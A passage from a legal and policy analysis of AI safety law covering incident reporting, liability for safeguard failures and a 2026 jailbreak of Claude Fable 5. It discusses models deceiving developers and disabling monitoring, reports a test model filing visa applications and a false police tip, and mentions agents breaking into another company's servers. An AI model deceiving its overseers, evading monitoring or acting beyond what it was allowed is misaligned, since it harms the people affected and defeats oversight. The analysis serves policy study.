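The reporting periods also start at different moments. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. If an engineer found clear evidence on March 1, 2027, the developer would have to report to New York's office by March 4 and to California's by March 16.

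Three of the four events that the states count as critical safety incidents require someone to have suffered harm:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

The fourth is the clause on deception, which can apply before anyone is hurt. California's wording is the same as New York's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois act as modelled on the other two, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three laws' definitions nearly identical. The clause applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to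 elicit the behaviour, and does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of California's law shortens this to "a model deliberately evading developer safeguards", which omits the last two conditions.

The place where a model switches off a recorder and lies about it can therefore decide whether the developer has to report it. On a plain reading of the clause:

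- In a test that tempts the model to do exactly this, the behaviour is not reportable, even if it occurs in every trial.
- In a hacking test, where the model does it to hide that it has left its assigned network, the exception should not apply, because the testers designed the evaluation to measure hacking and not deception. The developer must report it if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk.
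- In an ordinary programming job inside the company, it is reportable on the same condition.
- In a customer's office, where the recorder belongs to the customer, it is probably not reportable, because the model has not deceived its developer or subverted its developer's controls.

The exception makes sense because developers build staged tests to catch deception early. If every deception they caught this way counted as an official incident, they would have a reason to build fewer tests or easier ones. The state would also receive many reports about staged events.

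Its weakness is that the state may learn least about the best evidence. A developer can estimate how often a model misbehaves from a trap repeated 50 times, but not from a single event in ordinary use. The line between evaluation and ordinary use will also become harder to draw, because some models recognise artificial tests, which gives developers good reason to hide traps among real work. A lawyer could then argue over whether a given job was an "evaluation". The confidential summaries on internal use partly fill this gap, because a developer's framework must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight. Trap results can reach the state through these summaries, though only in condensed form and up to three months late.

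Harm or a security breach triggers the EU's deadlines, so a harmless deception inside the company would not usually trigger them. The states' incident rules are stricter on this point. The EU can still learn of the behaviour from the Model Report, where results from a trap count the same as other results.

AI companies now face a federal demand for disclosure as well as state rules. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models in testing had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a public web form. A department official said that nobody had processed them and that the model had not hacked any of the department's systems. Philadelphia police said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models"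 and that doing so was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

Based on the published facts, these events don't look like critical safety incidents under California's law. Nobody reported a death, an injury or a billion dollars in damage, and the model deceived government offices, not its developer. The events don't clearly fit the EU's categories either. The White House standard covers them, but it seems to cover almost anything, because the statement doesn't define an incident. Curi and colleagues noted that it doesn't name a penalty either. A developer has to guess whether 3 bad trials in 50 also count as an "incident", and what would happen if it guessed wrong.

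Provisions in New York and Illinois could reduce this overlap by letting each state designate a federal standard that is at least as strict as its own incident rules. A developer that meets the federal standard then meets the state's rules. The White House statement would be a poor candidate because it has no definition and no deadline more precise than "immediately". Under the engrossed bill, Illinois could designate federal rules only if they also included independent audits.

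### Publication and secrecy

Publishing a result lets outsiders check what the score means, as Kaur did with the model card for Claude 2. The Associated Press compared AI with cars, which a federal agency crashes into walls before analysing the data and sharing it with the public.

The comparison with car crash tests is limited because crash data wouldn't help someone carry out an attack, while a full record of a biology or hacking test might contain working instructions for one. Publishing test questions can also spoil them for later use. A developer that has to publish everything its staff find may also discourage them from looking hard or writing candidly.

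These arguments for withholding details apply more strongly to some parts of a test than to others. If a model gave usable help with 8 of 20 steps in making a pathogen, the steps and the answers should stay secret. The count, the number of attempts, the type of tester and the state of the safeguards could mostly be public. In some cases an attacker could use even the count to choose a model, at least until the developer has fixed the problem. Briefly delaying publication would deal with most such cases.

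The argument for secrecy is even weaker for the rules of testing. The White House may have reasons to hide the tasks in its framework, but a list of which models qualify, who tests them and what happens afterwards would do little to help anyone build a weapon. Keeping that list secret mainly disadvantages smaller developers and anyone trying to interpret a result.

When details have to stay secret, someone trustworthy should be able to compare the full result with the public summary. The EU's AI Office can do this because it receives the full report. In Illinois, auditors with access to unredacted documents will be able to do it from 2028. According to Crowell & Moring, the developer must also publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days and give the authorities a copy of the report on request.

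California has no such routine check. It relies more on employees, who can take evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general with legal protection against retaliation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. New York's act also lacks the audit and, according to MultiState, has no whistleblower protections of its own, so a misleading summary there could go unnoticed until an incident or an investigation brings out the full result.

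## Legal liability: what a known result exposes a developer to

A full test result often comes out only after something has gone wrong, as evidence in a legal dispute. Suppose a developer tests a new model's safeguards with 5,000 harmful requests, and 100 get through. An engineer writes in an internal report that "safeguards fail in 2% of attempts", and the company releases the model without changes. Months later, a criminal uses the model to help shut down a clinic's network, and a patient who misses treatment suffers a serious injury.

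The report doesn't prove that the developer did anything unlawful. How much it helps the patient, or an authority investigating the developer, depends on which body of law they rely on.

### Negligence

To win a negligence case, the patient generally has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused the injury. The report helps to show that the harm was foreseeable, because the developer had already measured a 2% failure rate.

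But a company can foresee a harm and still act reasonably, because no safeguard works every time. American lawyers often explain the difference with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while the man who should have been watching it was ashore. Under the Hand formula, a defendant should have taken a precaution if

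B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, B has to be less than the reduction in P × L.

Working out P from the 2% in the report also requires knowing how often a failure leads to harm. Suppose people make 500,000 harmful requests a year, so 10,000 get past the safeguards, and 1 in 1,000 of those leads to real harm, with an average loss of $400,000. The expected loss is then 10 × $400,000, or $4 million a year. A better filter would cut the failure rate to 0.5% and the expected loss to $1 million. If the filter costs $2 million a year, including the cost of annoying customers with mistaken refusals, the developer should have installed it, because it would have saved $3 million. If a second filter costs another $1 million a year and cuts the rate from 0.5% to 0.4%, it would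 save only $200,000, so the developer can reasonably do without it.

The weak point is the share of failures that lead to harm, which the test didn't measure. If that share is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the first filter saves only $300,000 a year, and the developer was not negligent in skipping it. The patient's lawyers could reply that attackers don't stop after one try, and that there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed.

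The developer might also argue that its rivals' safeguards fail more often, which would help its case but not settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, even though few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Causation is probably harder for the patient to prove than carelessness. A criminal chose to attack the clinic, and courts sometimes hold that a third party's crime breaks the link between a company's carelessness and the injury. They do so less readily if the crime was foreseeable, which the report also helps the patient show. Even so, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, told US senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports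 that there are few precedents on how careful AI companies have to be or how they share responsibility with users. California's suit against OpenAI over agents that hacked another company may produce one.

If an AI agent carries out the attack without instructions, other laws may not help much. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted there, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable.

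Knowledge can also increase what a defendant pays. American juries can award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a company that knew of a serious danger and consciously disregarded it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford knew from its own crash tests that the fuel system was weak, and had decided against fixes that would have cost a few dollars a car.

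### Defective products in the United States and the EU

Product liability depends more on whether a product was unsafe than on whether its maker was careless. US courts still disagree on whether an AI model is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes recent cases that move toward treating AI models as products, including *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed. The decision didn't establish that the chatbot was defective.

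If a model is a product, a claim about its safeguards would usually be a claim of defective design. In many states, the patient has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Courts compare the alternative's benefits with its costs, so the argument looks a lot like the Hand formula. The 2% report alone is not enough, but a second internal report showing that an affordable filter had cut the rate to 0.5% would greatly help the patient's case. Some states also use a consumer expectations test, which asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect. This test is hard to apply to a failure rate because few users know what rate to expect.

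The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will replace product liability rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. Under a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products that go on the market after December 8, 2026, so a model released on or before that date falls under the old rules.

Under the new directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient doesn't have to propose an alternative design. A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it. A rival's model with a 0.5% failure rate would not by itself prove a defect, because the directive says that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

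The patient also has to obtain the report. American plaintiffs can usually demand internal documents before trial, but getting them was much harder in many European countries. Under the directive, a claimant who shows that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, to the extent necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The developer might therefore have to provide a log of 5,000 test prompts with an explanation of what the 2% measures.

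The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court must presume a defect if:

- the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence after the court has ordered it;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

In technically complex cases, the court must also presume the defect or the causal link if the patient faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it but shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Chambers' *Defective by Design* argues that the first of them gives manufacturers a strong incentive to cooperate, since refusing to disclose now puts them at a legal disadvantage.

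A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is an objective standard, so it doesn't matter whether the developer knew. A developer that never tested its safeguards can't use this defence if ordinary red-teaming would have exposed the weakness. A developer that tested them and found a 2% failure rate can hardly use it for that weakness either, because its own result shows that the weakness could be discovered.

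The relevant time continues after release if the developer still controls the model. Suppose the failure rate is 2% at launch, but six months later attackers share a trick that raises it to 30%. If the developer could have updated the safeguards but didn't, it can't defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after launch.

The criminal's part in the attack doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the patient if a defect in the model also caused the injury, and the developer can't exclude that liability by contract. The directive compensates people, not companies, for injury and for damage to private property or data. The patient could therefore claim for the injury, but the clinic couldn't use the directive to claim for its lost income or damaged equipment. Free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

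EU directives take effect through national laws. In September 2026, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that three of the 27 member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished writing this directive into national law. Twelve more had drafts, and three of those, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven were at an early stage, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. If a country misses the December 9 deadline, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but a private claimant generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The patient might therefore benefit from the new presumptions in Lithuania but not in Spain.

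National laws can also differ after the deadline. Finland excludes the state-of-knowledge defence, so a developer there could be liable for a flaw that nobody could have found. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which would make it easier for claimants to trigger the presumption for complex cases. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for defence lawyers, doubt whether the directive allows this and expect claimants to choose the most favourable country.

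### Fines and civil penalties

Regulators can act even if nobody has been hurt. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion, while one with €200 million could face up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

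To fine the developer under the Act, the Commission would have to find that it intentionally or negligently broke a duty, for example by failing to reduce a systemic risk, giving officials misleading information or refusing them access to the model. A 2% failure rate is not in itself an offence. The report could help the developer by showing that it evaluated its safeguards, but if the developer then did nothing, the report could help the Commission by showing that the developer knew what it was neglecting. A fine might also help the patient's claim, if a court accepts the broken duty as a mandatory safety rule under the product liability directive. Courts have not yet decided whether the duties on general-purpose models count as such rules.

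California's penalties are much smaller. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure* explains that they depend on the violation's severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.0025% of that revenue. The penalty probably deters less than the publicity and private lawsuits that might follow.

The report exposes the developer to a penalty in California if the developer's safety framework ruled out releasing a model with a 2% failure rate, or if the developer misled the public about catastrophic risk. The statute exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer is probably safe saying "Our safeguards reduce the risk of misuse", but saying "Our safeguards prevent misuse for biological weapons" could be an offence if any of the 100 successful requests were about such weapons.

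### When a safety claim misleads customers or investors

Consumer law can apply to statements that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI, can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. If the developer advertises that its safeguards "block every harmful request", the report shows that the claim is false. If the developer had never tested the safeguards, it would still be exposed because it would have no reasonable basis for the claim.

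An accurate claim can also mislead. Suppose the developer advertises that its safeguards block 98% of harmful requests, which matches a test that tried each request once. Users can ask again, and with ten independent tries, there is about an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. A business that buys the model to handle patient records could reasonably say that the 98% figure gave it the wrong impression.

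The main American rule against securities fraud covers false statements about important facts and statements that mislead by leaving something out, but generally not complete silence. A company that says nothing about its safeguards therefore faces less risk under this rule than one that calls them "industry-leading" while its own tests show they are worse than its rivals'. Investors must also show intent or recklessness, and an internal report that reached senior managers would be useful evidence of either. The rules are stricter for the documents a company uses when it first sells shares to the public, where it can be liable for a serious omission even if it acted in good faith.

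American courts judge how important an uncertain event is to investors partly by its probability and magnitude, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). This resembles the right-hand side of the Hand formula, except that the loss is the investors' rather than the victims'. A 2% failure rate that leads to a few minor thefts might be trivial for investors but serious for the victims. The same rate might be very important to investors if the company could lose its largest customer because of it, even though nobody would be hurt.

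### Does liability reward testing less?

A cautious lawyer might conclude that the developer made a mistake by running the test. Without the report, the patient would find it harder to show that the harm was foreseeable, the case for punitive damages would be weaker, and fewer of the company's public statements would conflict with what it knew.

A simple calculation shows when this reasoning works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, which would cause $50 million of harm. A test that would reliably find it costs $1 million, and a complete fix costs $10 million. Testing and fixing if necessary has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 10, or $3 million. Not testing has an expected cost to victims of 0.2 × 50, or $10 million, so from society's point of view the developer should test. Whether it also pays the developer to do so depends on the liability rule:

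| When the developer has to pay | Its expected cost without the test | Its expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Only for flaws it knew about | $0 | $3 million |
| For flaws that reasonable testing would have found | $10 million | $3 million |
| For any flaw, and every victim can prove it | $10 million | $3 million |
| For any flaw, but without a test only 20% of the harm leads to successful claims | $2 million | $3 million |

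The argument for doing less testing clearly holds in the first row. But liability for negligence usually depends on what a developer knew or should have known, which is closer to the second row, and the EU's product liability rules are closer to the third. The last row is the more realistic worry, because even when the law doesn't excuse ignorance, victims may not be able to prove a flaw that nobody documented. In this example, the test pays for itself only if, without it, more than 30% of the harm would lead to successful claims.

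One response is to require testing, as the EU does for models with systemic risk. A developer of such a model can't lawfully avoid a bad result there by not testing. California requires much less. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* notes that the state doesn't require red-teaming or independent audits. Even where testing is required, a developer that fears the result may not test thoroughly.

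Under American product-safety law, companies must promptly report dangerous defects in consumer goods to a federal commission. The commission can treat a company as knowing what it would have known if it had exercised due care. Applying this rule to AI would remove most of the benefit of a deliberately weak test, but officials would still need a standard for what a careful developer would have found.

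Presumptions about missing evidence are of limited use here because they penalize a company more for hiding a report than for never writing one. American courts can let a jury assume that documents a company destroyed were unfavorable to it, and under the EU directive, courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. The directive's rule for complex cases is better suited to the problem because it can help a victim who struggles to prove a claim when no useful test exists.

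Records also help careful companies. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* advises developers to document their tests, the alternative designs they considered and the reasons for their choices, because these records may be critical in defending a negligence claim. In the Hand example, a developer that had installed the first filter could use its own figures to explain why it didn't install the second.

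I think the incentive problem is worst for a developer that tested its model, fixed what it reasonably could and accepted a remaining failure rate of 0.5%. After an accident, a jury may see the calculation behind that choice as a decision to trade injuries for money, which is how many people remember the Ford Pinto case. A developer that never made the calculation has no record of one to explain.

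Safe harbours are meant to limit this liability by protecting companies that meet certain conditions. US medical device law shows how much those conditions matter. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval blocks many state lawsuits over the design of the riskiest devices, because regulators have reviewed the evidence of their safety in detail. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused similar protection to a device that regulators cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. By the same logic, a developer whose model has been through a full safety review has a better case for protection than one whose model merely qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than its predecessor.

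California's safe harbour is narrower. Like New York and Illinois, the state can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own incident rules, which spares a developer duplicate reports but doesn't protect it from the patient's lawsuit. In the EU, following the voluntary Code of Practice probably wouldn't protect a developer either, because the product liability directive excuses a defect only if the developer can show that complying with legal requirements caused it.

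Lawmakers could also protect the test records instead of the company. Under a US law from 2005, hospitals can share reports on medical errors with specialist safety organisations, and patients' lawyers generally can't obtain those reports, though they can still use the medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect engineers' candid analysis while leaving the test results available to victims. Protecting the results as well would preserve the incentive to test but deprive victims of evidence they need.

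Nobody seems to have directly measured whether liability makes AI developers test less, but medicine provides some indirect evidence about openness. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where care had been inadequate. Kachalia and colleagues reported in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2010 that new claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other causes may explain part of the fall. It also concerned errors that had already happened, not the decision to look for new ones. Still, the result counts against the assumption that admitting a problem must lead to more lawsuits.

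Outside researchers can also weaken a developer's incentive to avoid testing. If they publish a weakness, the developer can no longer plausibly claim that it was impossible to discover. Researchers will do less of this if they fear prosecution or a lawsuit. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main hacking law, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith or close their accounts.

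### Proposals to widen or narrow liability

Some policymakers in Washington now treat liability as an alternative to regulation as well as an addition to it. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Several members of Congress want to change that law first, mostly because they doubt it covers AI agents.

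The broadest proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, announced on October 7 (Targeted News Service). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If the draft covers the kind of harm the injured patient suffered, whether a filter was worth $2 million would be largely irrelevant to the patient's case. The developer would have a reason to test even if the law didn't require it, as in the third row of the table, provided victims could prove their cases.

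Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would instead amend the main hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026, in Chinese) reports that a developer could face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Because of the words "should have known", a developer couldn't escape liability just by not measuring its model's hacking ability. A high score on a hacking test would be evidence of knowledge, but the developer could be liable only if it also lacked reasonable safeguards. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

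Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March would connect liability more directly with testing. It would let people sue for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", they wouldn't have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. Developers of advanced AI who failed to take part in mandatory federal evaluations could be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). At that rate, a developer would rarely save money by refusing.

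The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) proposes a model state bill that would declare the most powerful AI models to be products and make the rigour of testing before release a factor in judging whether they are defective. It would also bar a developer from arguing that its model "acted on its own", and void contracts that shift a developer's liability to smaller companies. The testing factor is attractive because a thorough test would help the defence even if it found a problem. But a court would still have to decide how much credit to give a developer that then ignored the result.

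Some proposals would narrow liability or move it to someone else. The RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, if the developers publish their models' specifications, PYMNTS reported. Professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give. That seems reasonable for errors that a doctor can check, but a doctor can't measure how often a model's safeguards fail. Pearson (2026) argues instead for shielding the end users of AI from negligence liability, because models are too complex and unpredictable for users to judge.

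Federal law could also override state penalties while still allowing private lawsuits. The House's draft Great American AI Act would place a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but not on laws of general applicability. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the bill could displace the California, New York and Illinois acts. Ordinary negligence and product liability claims would probably survive. Developers would face federal civil penalties instead of state ones, and licensed outside organisations would audit the largest developers twice a year.

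Senate negotiators are working on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give developers a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. No text had been published by mid-September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of that duty. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is not part of those talks, has proposed continuous testing and independent audits, with possible civil or criminal penalties, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

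Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In Europe, the gap is in negligence claims, which depend on fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims get evidence and prove causation in such claims, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the recent incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing, before a model is on sale. The product liability directive may not cover that harm, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If the developer's agent had broken into the clinic's network during an internal test, the patient might have to rely on national negligence law,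 without the product liability directive's presumptions.

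## Two findings of 2026 and how different authorities read them

In the summer of 2026, governments had to respond to two findings about AI models. Researchers found a gap in the safeguards of a model that was already on sale, and a group of AI agents broke into another company's servers during a test.

### A gap in Claude Fable 5's safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None found a "universal jailbreak",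 a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

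On June 26, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again but said nothing about Fable 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had weaker safeguards and the finding concerned Fable 5. This order makes some sense because Mythos 5 relies on Anthropic knowing who its users are. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so preventing misuse depended almost entirely on its safeguards.

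### Anthropic's reading and the government's

Anthropic judged the bypass by how much risk it added beyond that of models already available, and considered it minor because it gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company also gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all produced the same demonstration.

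Anthropic also argued that the bypass didn't reach anything its safeguards exist to prevent. Fable 5's filters deliberately block many probably harmless requests to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers bypassed the filters only for requests within that margin.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the outputs in the Amazon report but weaker evidence about the bypass technique. Suppose there are ten easy tasks that any recent model can do and ten hard ones that only Fable 5 can do. If researchers report only on easy tasks, their results look the same whether the bypass works only on the easy tasks or on all twenty. Telling these cases apart requires testing the bypass on the hard tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest model, but gives no figures for such a test.

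The government's reading is harder to describe because its letter to Anthropic did not explain the security concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

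According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, a US company had warned senior officials that the bypass opened up the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and didn't mention the exploit code, which it acknowledged on June 30. So the two sides may have disagreed about what the test showed as well as how much risk to accept.

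In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless gives the best case for acting anyway, which is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the model released, which makes sense when a mistake can't be undone. If a foreign intelligence service had used Fable 5 to find a way into a power company, changing the controls afterwards wouldn't help, whereas a needless suspension can be lifted within weeks.

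Anthropic said the suspension affected a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic was right about that if the standard was that any bypass justifies a recall. The government may have had a narrower standard, but nobody outside it could tell what that was. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a clear and transparent process set out in law.

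### The retest and the legal criticism

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. CAISI, the testing centre inside the same Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

If that account is accurate, the department had shut down a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly even before the fix. However, the account comes only from Anthropic and omits the number of attempts, the success rate and the protocol. Safeguards judged strong overall can also have one serious gap.

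When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The fix therefore probably did more to restore confidence in Fable 5's filters than to keep information about those vulnerabilities from attackers.

Lawyers criticised the directive mostly for its reach. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends private letters like this, usually about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter that cut off every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Mayer Brown adds that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving its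 code, is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

Other critics were more concerned about the lack of a standard. In an article summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when to use it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the directive the kind of mandatory approval regime that Trump's June 2 executive order had disclaimed. Because Anthropic had previewed the model for officials under the new voluntary arrangements, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) asks how voluntary such reviews really are.

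The lack of published reasons also invited suspicion about motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the government from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Nothing public shows that this dispute influenced the directive. But a regulator that doesn't say which result crossed which threshold can't easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

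The government might still have won in court. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that judges give the government considerable leeway on national security. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but the controls lasted only 18 days, so the case may never settle the main questions.

Customers in Britain and the EU lost access to both models because of a decision in Washington. As Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, this happened while G7 nations were meeting in Geneva. Anthropic's two statements mention no decision by a British or European authority about the bypass. The UK institute had no power to suspend or restore a model, and the European Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

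In the table, "inferred" marks a plain reading of a rule, as opposed to something an authority has decided.

| Authority or rule | What the bypass counted as | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | A national security risk that called for an export licence | Decided June 12, lifted June 30 |
| CAISI | A gap in otherwise very strong safeguards | Expert opinion without legal force, as told by Anthropic |
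| UK AI Security Institute | Research evidence about safeguards it had helped test | Inferred |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Evidence about cyber offence, which the developer must weigh when it judges whether the risk is acceptable | Inferred |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not a critical safety incident, because nobody reported an injury and the model did not deceive its developer | Inferred |

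### Four criteria for the severity of a bypass

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of any agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has begun to draft one. The proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. It is low if a free model would give the same answer and high if even experts would work much faster.
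- **Breadth** is the number of different attack tasks for which the same technique works.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A technique that works on the first try scores higher than one that needs skilled prompting and many retries.
- **Discoverability** is how easily someone else could obtain the technique. It is highest when instructions are already online.

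By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass would score low on capability gain and probably on breadth. The company has said too little publicly about the technique to score the other two.

The criteria would make arguments like the one in June more precise, because each side would have to say which score it disputes, but they wouldn't settle what to do. Suppose each criterion is scored from 1 to 5. A well-known trick that gets routine help from a model might score 1 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 5 for ease and 5 for discoverability. A rare, laborious technique that unlocks expert-level attacks on many kinds of target might score 5, 5, 2 and 1. Both sets of scores add up to 13 and multiply to 50, so neither the sum nor the product distinguishes the two cases.

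An authority worried about ordinary criminals might weight ease and discoverability heavily, because most criminals would give up on the laborious technique. Those two criteria should matter much less under the export directive, because a foreign intelligence service has skilled staff and plenty of time, and a difficult technique that few people know about could be what it wants. The two authorities could agree on all four scores and still disagree about which jailbreak is worse.

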